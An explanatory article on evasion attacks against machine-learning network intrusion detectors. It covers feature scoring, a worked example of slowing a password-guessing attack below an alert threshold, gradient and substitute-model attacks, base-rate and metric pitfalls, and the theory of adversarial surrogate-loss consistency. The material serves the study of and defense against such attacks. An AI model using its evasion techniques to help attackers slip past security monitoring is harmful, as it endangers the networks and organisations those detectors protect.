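# Evasion Attacks on Machine-Learning Intrusion Detection and the Gap Between Training Loss and Security Goal

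## How learned intrusion detectors work and what an evasion attack is

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS, or "detector" for short) watches network traffic and raises alerts about suspected attacks. Traditional detectors compare traffic with descriptions of known attacks that experts write by hand. A learned detector uses a statistical model instead. Engineers collect recordings of ordinary traffic, and usually of attacks as well, and a training program adjusts the model until it separates malicious traffic from benign traffic.

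An evasion attack is a change to an input, made at the time of use, so that a trained detector labels malicious traffic benign. Such attacks exploit an assumption shared by almost all data-mining algorithms, that the data is produced without regard to the person analysing it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out this assumption in *Adversarial Classification* in 2004. They named intrusion detection among the fields where it is plainly false, because the people who produce the malicious data want the classifier to miss it.

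### One connection, from packets to alert

Suppose an attacker runs a program that tries one password after another on a company's remote-login server. The attacker's computer and the server exchange packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and the detector receives copies. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes the usual arrangement, in which a passive device copies every packet on the wire, whatever its destination, and can do so without the monitored machines detecting it. The drawback is that the device has no control over the traffic, which continues unmonitored if the device crashes.

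Software next groups the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection into a flow and summarises it for the detector. In this example, the flow lasts 4 seconds and contains 60 packets and 9,000 bytes. These three numbers form the feature vector, the list of numbers that the model receives. Real feature vectors often have dozens of entries. Remote-login sessions are normally encrypted, so the detector cannot read the password guesses and has to work from timings, counts and sizes.

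Seconds and bytes are not comparable, so the software rescales each feature, commonly to a range from 0 to 1. If the largest values in the training data were 40 seconds, 200 packets and 30,000 bytes, the flow becomes (0.10, 0.30, 0.30). The model turns this vector into a score. The simplest model is a weighted sum, and with weights of −2, 3 and 1 the result is

score = (−2 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.30) + (1 × 0.30) = 1.0

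The operator has set a threshold of 0.8. The score exceeds it, so the detector raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to block the sender or dismiss the alert as a false alarm. With a threshold of 1.1, the same flow would not have raised an alert. In malware detection, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), designers often set the threshold conservatively to avoid false alarms because benign files are so common. An attacker then doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection.

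### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Signature detection looks for a fixed pattern. Ptacek and Newsham give the example of a detector that searches web requests for "phf", the name of a server script that attackers once exploited. Signatures seldom raise false alarms, but they need constant updating and miss attacks that nobody has described yet, according to the survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024).

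A supervised classifier learns from flows labelled benign or malicious. Examples include the weighted sum above, decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes.

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags departures from it. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a feature vector into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on benign flows, it rebuilds similar flows well and unusual ones badly, so the detector uses the rebuilding error as the anomaly score. Such a detector can catch attacks that no one has recorded before, but it also flags harmless traffic that is unusual. Ennaji and colleagues report that it has a higher false-alarm rate than signature systems. One system in their survey combines two neural networks. An autoencoder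 picks out anomalous flows, and a second network trains on those flows to label traffic as normal or malicious.

Learned classifiers and anomaly detectors both compare a score with a threshold, so an evader has to move the score of the attack traffic across that threshold. Against a classifier, it may be enough to make the traffic unlike the recorded attacks, whereas against an anomaly detector the traffic has to resemble ordinary traffic.

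### How training sets the weights

The weights −2, 3 and 1 are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A deep neural network can have millions of them, but the procedure is much the same.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. A common choice, cross-entropy, starts by turning the score into a probability. The password flow scored 0.2 above the threshold, and the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), gives a 55% probability that the flow is malicious. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. Had the model given the correct label 99%, the loss would be 0.01; at 1% it would be 4.6. Ennaji and colleagues write the whole aim of training as a search for the parameters θ that minimise the sum of the losses over the training set:

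minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ, x, y)

where x is a feature vector, y its correct label and ℓ the loss.

The search uses a gradient, which is a list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. For this flow, the packet weight's slope is (0.55 − 1) × 0.30 = −0.135, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.1, the packet weight goes from 3 to 3.0135. The program repeats this over the training flows, usually many times, until the loss stops falling.

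The same arithmetic shows how the loss changes when the weights stay fixed and the *flow* changes. The slopes are now (0.55 − 1) × (−2, 3, 1), or roughly (0.90, −1.35, −0.45). The loss on this malicious flow goes up if the connection lasts longer, or if it carries fewer packets or bytes. An attacker can use these slopes to adjust traffic so that the loss rises, just as an engineer uses the slopes for the weights to make it fall. Decision trees have no useful slope of this kind because their output jumps from one value to another, so attacks on them need another search method.

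### Evasion and the size of a change

Suppose the attacker slows the program so that the connection lasts 8.8 seconds instead of 4. The scaled duration rises from 0.10 to 0.22, the score drops to 0.76, and the detector raises no alert, even though the server has received the same guesses. The new flow is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Shifting each of the three scaled features by 0.04 has the same effect on the score.

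| Flow | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Score | L2 change | L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 s | 60 | 9,000 | 1.00 (alert) | – | – |
| Slowed down | 8.8 s | 60 | 9,000 | 0.76 (no alert) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All three altered | 5.6 s | 52 | 7,800 | 0.76 (no alert) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The last two columns show the norms that most attack papers use. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any one feature. Researchers usually give the attacker a perturbation budget, written epsilon, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. An L-infinity budget of 0.05 would allow the third flow in the table but not the second.

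For a real attacker, the ranking could easily be the reverse. Waiting has little downside, whereas sending eight fewer packets might break the attack. The norms suit images, because people don't notice a tiny change to every pixel, but nobody looks at a flow that way. It therefore matters whether an experimenter changed the feature vector directly (feature space) or changed real packets and recomputed the features (traffic space). The US standards agency NIST (2025) stresses in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that adversarial examples in security applications have to respect the rules of the application. Methods carried over from images often produce examples that could not exist.

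An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with its training. For example, a poisoning attacker might send crafted traffic into a network whose operator is recording it for the next round of training. NIST distinguishes the two by whether they happen during training or deployment, and a defence against one may not help against the other.

### What the attacker knows

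Computing the slopes above required the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is said to have white-box access. An attacker with black-box access lacks the weights and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Many studies assume something in between, often called gray-box access, such as knowing the features but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, but defends studying white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case.

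Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, argue that a black-box attacker, who supposedly has zero knowledge of the detector, must still know what it is for and which changes could affect its features. They give the example of a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run, where adding code that never executes will not change the verdict. An attacker who knows this much can gather similar data, train a substitute model to imitate the target, compute adversarial examples on the substitute with full white-box access, and send them to the real detector. The attack depends on transfer, which means that an example made against one model also fools another.

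### Evasion before and after 2013

Evasion of network detectors predates learned detectors. Ptacek and Newsham exploited differences between how a signature detector and the machine it protects handle packets. If the detector accepts a packet that the destination discards, an attacker can insert junk into the detector's version of the conversation until no signature matches. If the destination accepts a packet that the detector discards, the detector misses part of the attack. They tested four of the most popular commercial systems, and all four were vulnerable to every technique. Vendors could fix the holes that came from programming errors, such as failing to verify a checksum. Other holes arose because the detector cannot tell from a packet on the wire how its destination will treat it. Even with a perfect copy of the traffic, a learned detector may fail because training put its decision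 boundary where an attack can get around it.

The first evasion attacks researchers analyzed were on spam filters. Dalvi and colleagues computed the best strategy for a spammer who knew the filter perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it. Meanwhile, spammers misspelled suspicious words and added innocent ones. From 2005 they also put their text into images, and when filters began to read that text, spammers added noise to the images. Network researchers described a similar tactic, the mimicry attack, in which an attacker gives malicious packets the statistical properties of legitimate traffic to get past an anomaly detector.

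Researchers began using gradients for evasion attacks in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper later posted online, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. They reasoned that a small shift in the threshold would catch a file that had only just crossed the boundary, so their attack lowers the score as far as possible within a maximum distance of the original file. Removing keywords tends to corrupt a PDF, so they allowed only additions. With the false-alarm rate held at 0.5%, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Attackers who had to train a substitute classifier on 100 files labelled by the target did only slightly worse than attackers with perfect knowledge of the target.

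Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in these tests because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled files towards known benign ones, the attack worked much better against the networks too. The networks had seemed robust because of a weakness in the search method, so judging a defence by one failed attack can be misleading. The experiment used only 500 malicious and 500 benign files, but it limited the attack to changes that an attacker could make to a real file. Many later studies of network traffic do not apply such a limit.

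In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. The changes were too small to see, and many of them also fooled networks with different designs or different training data. The paper coined the term "adversarial example" and drew so much attention that newcomers took it for the beginning of the subject. Biggio and Roli objected to this in 2017, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) were still correcting it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The decade of neglected work before it matters here because it dealt with spam, malware and network traffic, where the adversary was real from the start and the altered attack still had to work.

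### The datasets

Most experiments on learned network detectors use one or more of four public datasets, and audits have since found faults in some of them.

- NSL-KDD (2009) is a cleaned-up selection from the KDD Cup 1999 records, which go back to traffic simulated for a US military research programme in 1998.
- UNSW-NB15 (2015) mixes normal traffic with nine families of attack, generated in a laboratory at the University of New South Wales in Canberra.
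- CICIDS2017 covers five days on a test network at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, where scripts imitated the ordinary users.
- CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a larger successor that the same institute and Canada's Communications Security Establishment built on Amazon's cloud.

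## What operators want from a detector and what training minimises

A company runs an intrusion detector to avoid harm, such as data theft or server outages. It also wants few false alarms, because each one takes up an analyst's time. Training minimises a much simpler quantity, the sum of the losses over a set of recorded flows. Four substitutions turn the company's goal into that sum.

| What the operator wants | What training uses instead | What drops out |
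|---|---|---|
| Little harm, at a bearable cost in analysts' time | Few wrong labels | The difference in cost between one error and another |
| Few wrong labels | A low smooth loss, such as cross-entropy | Whether each flow ends up on the right side of the threshold |
| Good results on future traffic | Good results on recorded traffic | The real share of attacks, and any behaviour missing from the recording |
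| Good results against attackers who react to the detector | Good results on inputs that stay fixed | The reaction |

An operator can partly compensate for what the first three leave out, mostly by moving the threshold or weighting the training examples, but neither method accounts for the attacker's reaction.

### Harm and the error rate

The zero-one error is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. It treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. An operator who could put a price on each would minimise

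(cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms).

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1 in 1,001. Minimising the error rate sets the threshold at 50% instead.

Even when some errors are weighted more heavily than others, the training loss is a sum over flows or alerts, whereas harm comes from incidents. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 14.4 million network alerts that a rule-based monitor raised at an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022. Only 1,114 of the alerts came from successful attacks. One intrusion into a database server produced 1,101 of them, a second incident produced 12 and a third produced one. A filter that kept only the database alerts would detect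 98.8% of the alerts from successful attacks but miss two of the three incidents.

The labels are also a problem. At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched activity with a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled scan of the centre's own machines. Yang and colleagues argue that neither "malicious" nor "benign" suits these cases. If engineers mark them malicious, the model may learn to raise even more alerts that nobody needs, but the traffic looks too much like an attack to be marked benign. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic questioned 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022) and found that most alarms described as false positives were benign triggers. A classifier that reproduced every label perfectly could therefore still raise more alerts than analysts can handle.

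### The error rate and the smooth loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly. A small change to a weight alters the number of errors only if some flow's score crosses the threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Searching without gradients does not help much either, because finding the linear boundary with the fewest errors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss in place of the error rate, such as cross-entropy, which falls a little whenever a score moves in the right direction.

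A model can have a lower cross-entropy loss than another and still make more errors. For example, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 51% on each of two flows makes no errors and has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives the correct labels 99% and 45% gets the second flow wrong, but its average loss is 0.40 because its higher confidence on the first flow lowers the average more than the mistake raises it. Consistency theorems give the conditions under which minimising a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy, also minimises the error rate.

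A stronger reason than convenience for using a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy is that it is lowest on average when the model's output equals the true probability of an attack. A well-trained model therefore gives the operator a probability, to which the operator can later apply any costs for false alarms and missed attacks. A model trained only to minimise errors has to determine only whether each flow's probability of being an attack is above or below 50%, which is nearly useless to an operator whose cut-off is 1 in 1,001.

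### One million flows, 100 attacks

Suppose 100 flows in a million are malicious, and a detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 99 of the malicious flows and 1% of the 999,900 benign ones, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than 1% of the 10,098 alerts are real.

The share of alerts that are real is called precision. In general,

precision = (D × b) / (D × b + F × (1 − b)),

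where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of flows that are malicious. For half the alerts to be real, the 99 true alerts would have to come with only 99 false ones, so F would have to be about 0.01%. Raising D to a perfect 100% would add one true alert.

Axelsson introduced this calculation to the field in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions affect 20 of those records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 records, two-thirds of alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, however, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms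 limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise attacks. In the published results he reviewed, several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to his requirement.

He acknowledged that his figures for the site were guesses. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

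Later measurements support this arithmetic. At the supercomputing centre, about 0.01% of alerts belonged to successful attacks, even though the monitoring rules did not raise alerts on ordinary traffic. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. This was one research centre with an unusually open network, but surveys of other organisations found similar overload. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had seven people to handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. If those seven did nothing else for eight hours, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for this work, commissioned the survey. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a separate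 survey by the training organisation SANS, in which two-thirds of security teams could not keep pace. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) lists false positives as the leading operational burden.

### Balanced classes and thresholds

Researchers often train on equal numbers of malicious and benign flows, because a model that sees 9,999 benign flows for every attack can reach a low loss while learning little about attacks. Balancing the classes changes what a score means. A score of 0.5 now means that the flow is as typical of attacks as of benign traffic, so it provides no evidence either way. The probability of an attack is then the base rate, 0.01% in this example.

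For other scores, multiply the odds by 1/9,999. The password-guessing flow from the previous section had a probability of 55%, or odds of 1.22 to 1. If that model had learned from balanced classes, the real odds would be 1.22 × (1/9,999), a probability of about 0.012%. The model's highest possible score for a flow within the range of its training data is 4, which would correspond to a real probability of only 0.25%.

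An operator who knows the base rate can make the correction by moving the cut-off, without retraining the model. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should alert when the balanced model's output exceeds about 0.91. Keeping the cut-off at 0.5 implies that a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms, which few people who balance a dataset intend. Weighting the training loss can achieve the same result if each benign flow in the balanced data counts about ten times as much as each malicious one.

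In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) balanced the classes in their two datasets by drawing 50,000 flows per class from each. Attacks made up 4% of the flows in one dataset and 12% in the other, and they wanted to compare results without that difference interfering. They warned readers not to take the resulting precision as an estimate for a real network.

Such a sample also limits what an operator can fix. Atif and Ali kept about 2% of the benign flows in their smaller dataset, and those flows will include few examples of the odd but harmless traffic that usually causes false alarms. An operator also cannot accurately set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.01% using 50,000 benign flows. That rate corresponds to five false alarms, and a count of five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.003% to 0.023%.

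### Better scores, worse detectors

In the example of one million flows, choosing by accuracy would favour a detector that never raises an alert over the one that catches 99 attacks out of 100. The first has an accuracy of 99.99% and the second 99.00%.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, avoids this, but it depends heavily on the mix of traffic in the test. The detector with 99% detection and 1% false alarms has an F1 of 0.99 on balanced classes and 0.02 on the million flows. A detector that flags every flow in a balanced test scores 0.67. Atif and Ali encountered this problem when they moved a language model trained on one network's flows to another network. The model's F1 was moderate even though it flagged 78% of the benign flows.

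A small gain in F1 can also hide a worse trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), a paper on industrial networks, compares a neural network with a hybrid model on test data in which a third of the examples are attacks. The hybrid has higher accuracy (99.57% against 99.56%) and higher F1 (99.36% against 99.35%). It misses 17 attacks where the network misses 42, but raises 259 false alarms where the network raises 240. At a base rate of 1 attack in 10,000 examples, the same error rates would give the hybrid about 3,800 additional false alarms for each additional attack it caught. The gap of 19 false alarms comes from a single training run and is too small to rank the two models, but a table of accuracy and F1 would not show that the hybrid raised more false alarms.

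The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the base rate. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area equals the chance that a random malicious flow scores higher than a random benign one. Most of the area lies at false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. The following example uses two invented detectors, with straight lines joining the known points on their curves, and an operator who can tolerate 100 false alarms per million flows.

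| | Known point on the curve | AUC | Attacks caught (of 100) at 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70% detection at 0.01% false alarms | 0.85 | 70 |
| Detector B | 99% detection at 1% false alarms | 0.99 | 1 |

B has much the better AUC, but under this limit it is nearly worthless.

The same problem occurs in other kinds of detection. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested tools that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of cases, it produced 12 false alerts for every true one. A second had an AUC of 0.936 and better precision, but at a threshold also meant to catch 80% of attacks, it caught only 68% of those in the test, even though no attacker was trying to evade it.

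### Recorded traffic and future traffic

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used learned anomaly detectors despite years of research on them. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Standard classification assumes a closed world, in which the training data covers every class that matters, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic.

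They also compared intrusion detection with fields where machine learning had succeeded. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, and a spelling checker can correct letters that a program misreads in printed text. In intrusion detection, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do great damage. Benign traffic also varies far more than outsiders expect. Connection lengths and data volumes can swing widely within hours, so a recording of one week may be a poor guide to the next. An anomaly is only a statistical oddity, so somebody still has to work out whether it means an attack, a broken printer or a new employee.

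Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still work for intrusion detection. They advised researchers to target a narrow, well-understood kind of attack, keep false alarms down and find out what the detector's output means to network operators. Larger and more varied traffic recordings also help if they contain relevant examples, but datasets can contain misleading cues that let a model score well without recognising attacks.

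### What can be repaired

Operators can bring a trained detector closer to what they want in several ways. Restricting it to riskier traffic raises the base rate of attacks, which improves precision as much as a lower false-alarm rate does. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example from defences against fraudulent calls. A defence that wrongly stops 1% of benign calls has a precision of about 47% when 1 call in 100 is an attack. When 1 in 1,000 is an attack, it must wrongly stop no more than 0.1% of benign calls to do as well. Operators can also choose how long to wait before acting on a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies this choice for a given detector, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

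Another option is to rank alerts instead of applying a fixed threshold. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, sorted alerts by score so that analysts could work down the list until they ran out of time. An alert scores higher if, for example, many different rules fire on the same machine within a short time, or if alerts of that type are rare. Across eight datasets, this ranking reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the severity that the rule's author had assigned. AUC has the weakness described above, and most of the data came from test networks. Still, the method needs no retraining and very little computing power, so a good part of the alert problem seems fixable without changing the detector.

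All these repairs depend on attacks continuing to look as they did in the data. The slowed password-guessing program gets past the threshold of 0.8 once its connection lasts 8 seconds. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, the attacker needs 10 seconds. With each further reduction of 0.1, the attacker needs another two seconds and the operator gets more false alarms across all benign traffic. Weighting attacks more heavily in training does not help much either, because the recording contains only the fast version of the attack.

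Some repairs make evasion easier. Raising the threshold to reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01% has this effect, as it does in malware detection. Many operators also write exclusions, which stop a rule from alerting on some familiar activity. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), exclusions accumulate and persist in rule repositories, and each one would let an attack that resembles the excluded activity pass without an alert from that rule.

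Successful evasion would also be hard to notice. If every attacker in the million-flow example got past the detector, the number of alerts would fall from 10,098 to 9,999, a drop of less than 1%. The false-alarm rate and every score on the recorded test set would stay the same.

How much this matters depends on how many attackers bother. Sommer and Paxson thought the risk small in many environments, because evading a particular model takes skill and time, and most attackers simply go after whatever machines they find vulnerable. Where attackers do adapt, the loss itself has to include their changes. One way to write this is

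minimise over θ: Σ max over allowed δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ is a change to a malicious flow, and training counts the worst version of each flow that the attacker could produce. Someone still has to decide which changes to allow. If the set is too small, it leaves out things that real attackers can do. If it is too large, it includes changes that would break the attack, and the detector may raise false alarms on benign traffic to guard against flows that nobody could send.

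## When a lower training loss means fewer errors under attack

Training on the worst version of each malicious flow still minimises a loss, while the operator wants to minimise missed attacks and false alarms. The two goals would agree if driving the worst-case loss to its minimum always drove the errors under attack to their minimum too. The common losses have the equivalent property when there is no attacker but not when there is one, although the best-known failure involves traffic on which no detector could do better than guessing.

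### Consistency without an attacker

Write y = +1 for a malicious flow and y = −1 for a benign one, and let f(x) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that a positive f(x) raises an alert. The product y × f(x) is the margin. It is positive when the detector labels the flow correctly, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side. For two classes, cross-entropy depends on the margin alone:

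φ(t) = ln(1 + e^(−t))

The password-guessing flow has a margin of 0.2, which gives the same loss of 0.60 as before. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), instead. Both functions are convex, which means a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve. Convex losses are popular because they are easier to minimise.

The surrogate risk is the average of the loss φ over all the traffic the detector could meet, recorded or not. A loss is consistent if, whatever the traffic looks like, any sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value also has an error rate that does so. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex margin loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Frank (2025) starts from this theorem in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for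 Binary Classification*. Cross-entropy has a slope of −1/2 at zero and the hinge loss a slope of −1, so both are consistent. The function max(0, −t) is not, because it has a kink at zero. With this loss, a detector that scored every flow zero would reach the lowest possible loss without separating attacks from other traffic.

To see why the slope matters, take all the flows that share one feature vector, and suppose that a fraction η of them is malicious. If the detector gives them the score α, their average loss is

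η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

At α = 0 the slope of this expression is (2η − 1) × φ′(0). With η = 0.7 and cross-entropy, that is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so the loss falls as the score rises above zero. Because the expression is convex, its minimum is at a positive score, about 0.85. The detector therefore raises an alert, which is the right choice for flows that are malicious more often than not.

A loss is calibrated if it leads to the right label at each feature vector in this way. Without an attacker, training can in principle set the score at each feature vector separately, so calibration and consistency are equivalent.

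Bartlett and his co-authors also bounded how quickly the error falls. For cross-entropy, the error rate exceeds its minimum by at most about √(2 × excess loss), where the excess loss is the surrogate risk minus its own minimum. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore still allows 14 percentage points of avoidable errors. False alarms matter to operators at a scale of 0.01 percentage points, and guaranteeing an error rate that close to the minimum would require an excess loss below five billionths. The bound covers the worst case. If no feature vector is about equally likely to be malicious or benign, the avoidable errors shrink in proportion to the excess loss.

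### What changes when the attacker can move

The robust error is the share of flows the detector mislabels after the worst allowed change. Its surrogate is the average worst-case loss from the end of the previous section.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex margin loss is consistent for the robust error. The key step is Jensen's inequality, which for a convex φ gives

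½ φ(α) + ½ φ(−α) ≥ φ(0).

A score of zero therefore minimizes the average loss at a feature vector that is malicious half the time. This is harmless in ordinary classification, where either label would be wrong half the time, but an attacker can exploit it. Scores near zero can be slightly positive at one point and slightly negative at a neighboring one, and the attacker can choose between the two points.

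The standard counterexample exploits this. Suppose that malicious and benign flows are equally common and that both are spread evenly over the same ball in feature space, whose radius equals the attacker's budget ε. The features carry no information, so even without an attack every detector is wrong at least half the time. Now consider a detector whose score is 1/n everywhere except at the exact centre of the ball, where it is −1/n. It flags every flow that is not at the centre. Every malicious flow lies within ε of the centre, so the attacker can move it there and avoid the alert. The benign flows stay where they are and raise false alarms. The detector is wrong about everything, yet its loss approaches the minimum as n grows:

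| Detector | Average cross-entropy after the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1.3133 | 100% |
| n = 10 | 0.7444 | 100% |
| n = 100 | 0.6982 | 100% |
| n = 1,000 | 0.6936 | 100% |
| Score of 0 everywhere (never alerts) | 0.6931 | 50% |

By Jensen's inequality, no detector can have a loss below φ(0) = ln 2, or 0.6931. Training that pushed the loss towards this value could produce a detector from the upper rows as easily as the one in the last row. A neural network's score cannot jump at a single special point, but a narrow dip around the centre would have almost the same effect.

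Mathematicians usually let the attacker alter benign inputs too. The counterexample holds without that assumption, so it still applies to intrusion detection, where nobody disguises ordinary traffic as an attack. Its practical relevance is limited, though, because it compares a detector that never raises an alert with one that is always wrong, and an operator would reject both.

Some losses avoid the problem. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a loss is consistent under attack exactly when the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) is strictly below φ(0). One example is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays there. With ρ = 1, the average loss at an evenly split feature vector is 1 for a score of zero but 0.5 for a score of +1 or −1. The detectors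 in the table would then have twice the minimum loss, however large n became. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, is also consistent under attack if it is shifted to the right, as Meunier and colleagues had conjectured. The unshifted sigmoid is not consistent, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is the same for every α, so zero is again as good as any other score.

These losses bring back part of the problem that surrogate losses were meant to solve. The ρ-margin loss is flat for every negative margin, so its gradient on a misclassified flow is zero, and gradient descent can't use that flow to correct the model.

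Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) showed that convex losses are not calibrated for linear models under attack, and described non-convex losses that are. They also stated that calibration guarantees consistency, but withdrew the statement in a corrigendum after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) found a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. The guarantee fails because calibration considers one feature vector at a time, while under attack the loss on a flow depends on the scores of all its neighbours.

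Awasthi and colleagues also concluded that no continuous loss is consistent under attack without assumptions about the data, which seems to contradict the later result of Frank and Niles-Weed. The results may conflict because their definitions differ. Awasthi and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Meunier and colleagues pointed out that, under this rule, no convex loss is consistent even without an attacker.

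### Where convex losses still work

A loss counts as consistent only if it works for every possible distribution of traffic, so even an unusual counterexample disqualifies it. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) asked which distributions make the usual losses fail. The answer depends on the adversarial Bayes classifier, a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. For continuous data distributions, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack exactly when this classifier is essentially unique.

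Frank's earlier *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines "essentially" as it is used here. Two best classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them, meaning one that agrees with both wherever they agree, is also a best classifier. In the counterexample, "always alert" and "never alert" both have a robust error of 50%. The detectors in the table lie between them but have a robust error of 100%, so the best classifier is not essentially unique.

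In a more natural case, a single feature follows two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0.3 for malicious flows and 0.7 for benign ones. According to Frank, the best robust classifier is unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the centres, here 0.2. With a larger budget, an attacker who can move both kinds of flow can make them look identical. No detector can then beat guessing, so the guarantee fails only where it would have been of little use. An attacker who can move only the malicious flows would need a budget of 0.4 to make the two curves coincide. If the curves instead share a centre and differ in width, the best robust classifier is unique at every budget.

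Frank also found a distribution for which the best classifier under attack is not unique at any attack budget, however small, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. Nobody has a general test for when this happens. The methods for checking uniqueness mostly apply to data with a single feature, whereas detectors use dozens.

Packet counts are whole numbers and flags are 0 or 1, so network data does not follow a continuous distribution, under which every individual feature vector has probability zero. An automated scan can send thousands of flows with the same few values, so one feature vector may account for a noticeable share of the traffic. Frank's uniqueness theorem does not cover such data, and extending it is an open problem.

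Meunier and colleagues and Frank both showed that if some classifier has a robust error of zero, any margin loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack, with no need for continuity. A robust error of zero requires attacks and benign traffic to be so far apart that no allowed change can make them overlap. This could be true of a flood of connection requests, which has to be large to work. It is less likely for slow password guessing, because a person who keeps mistyping a password produces similar traffic.

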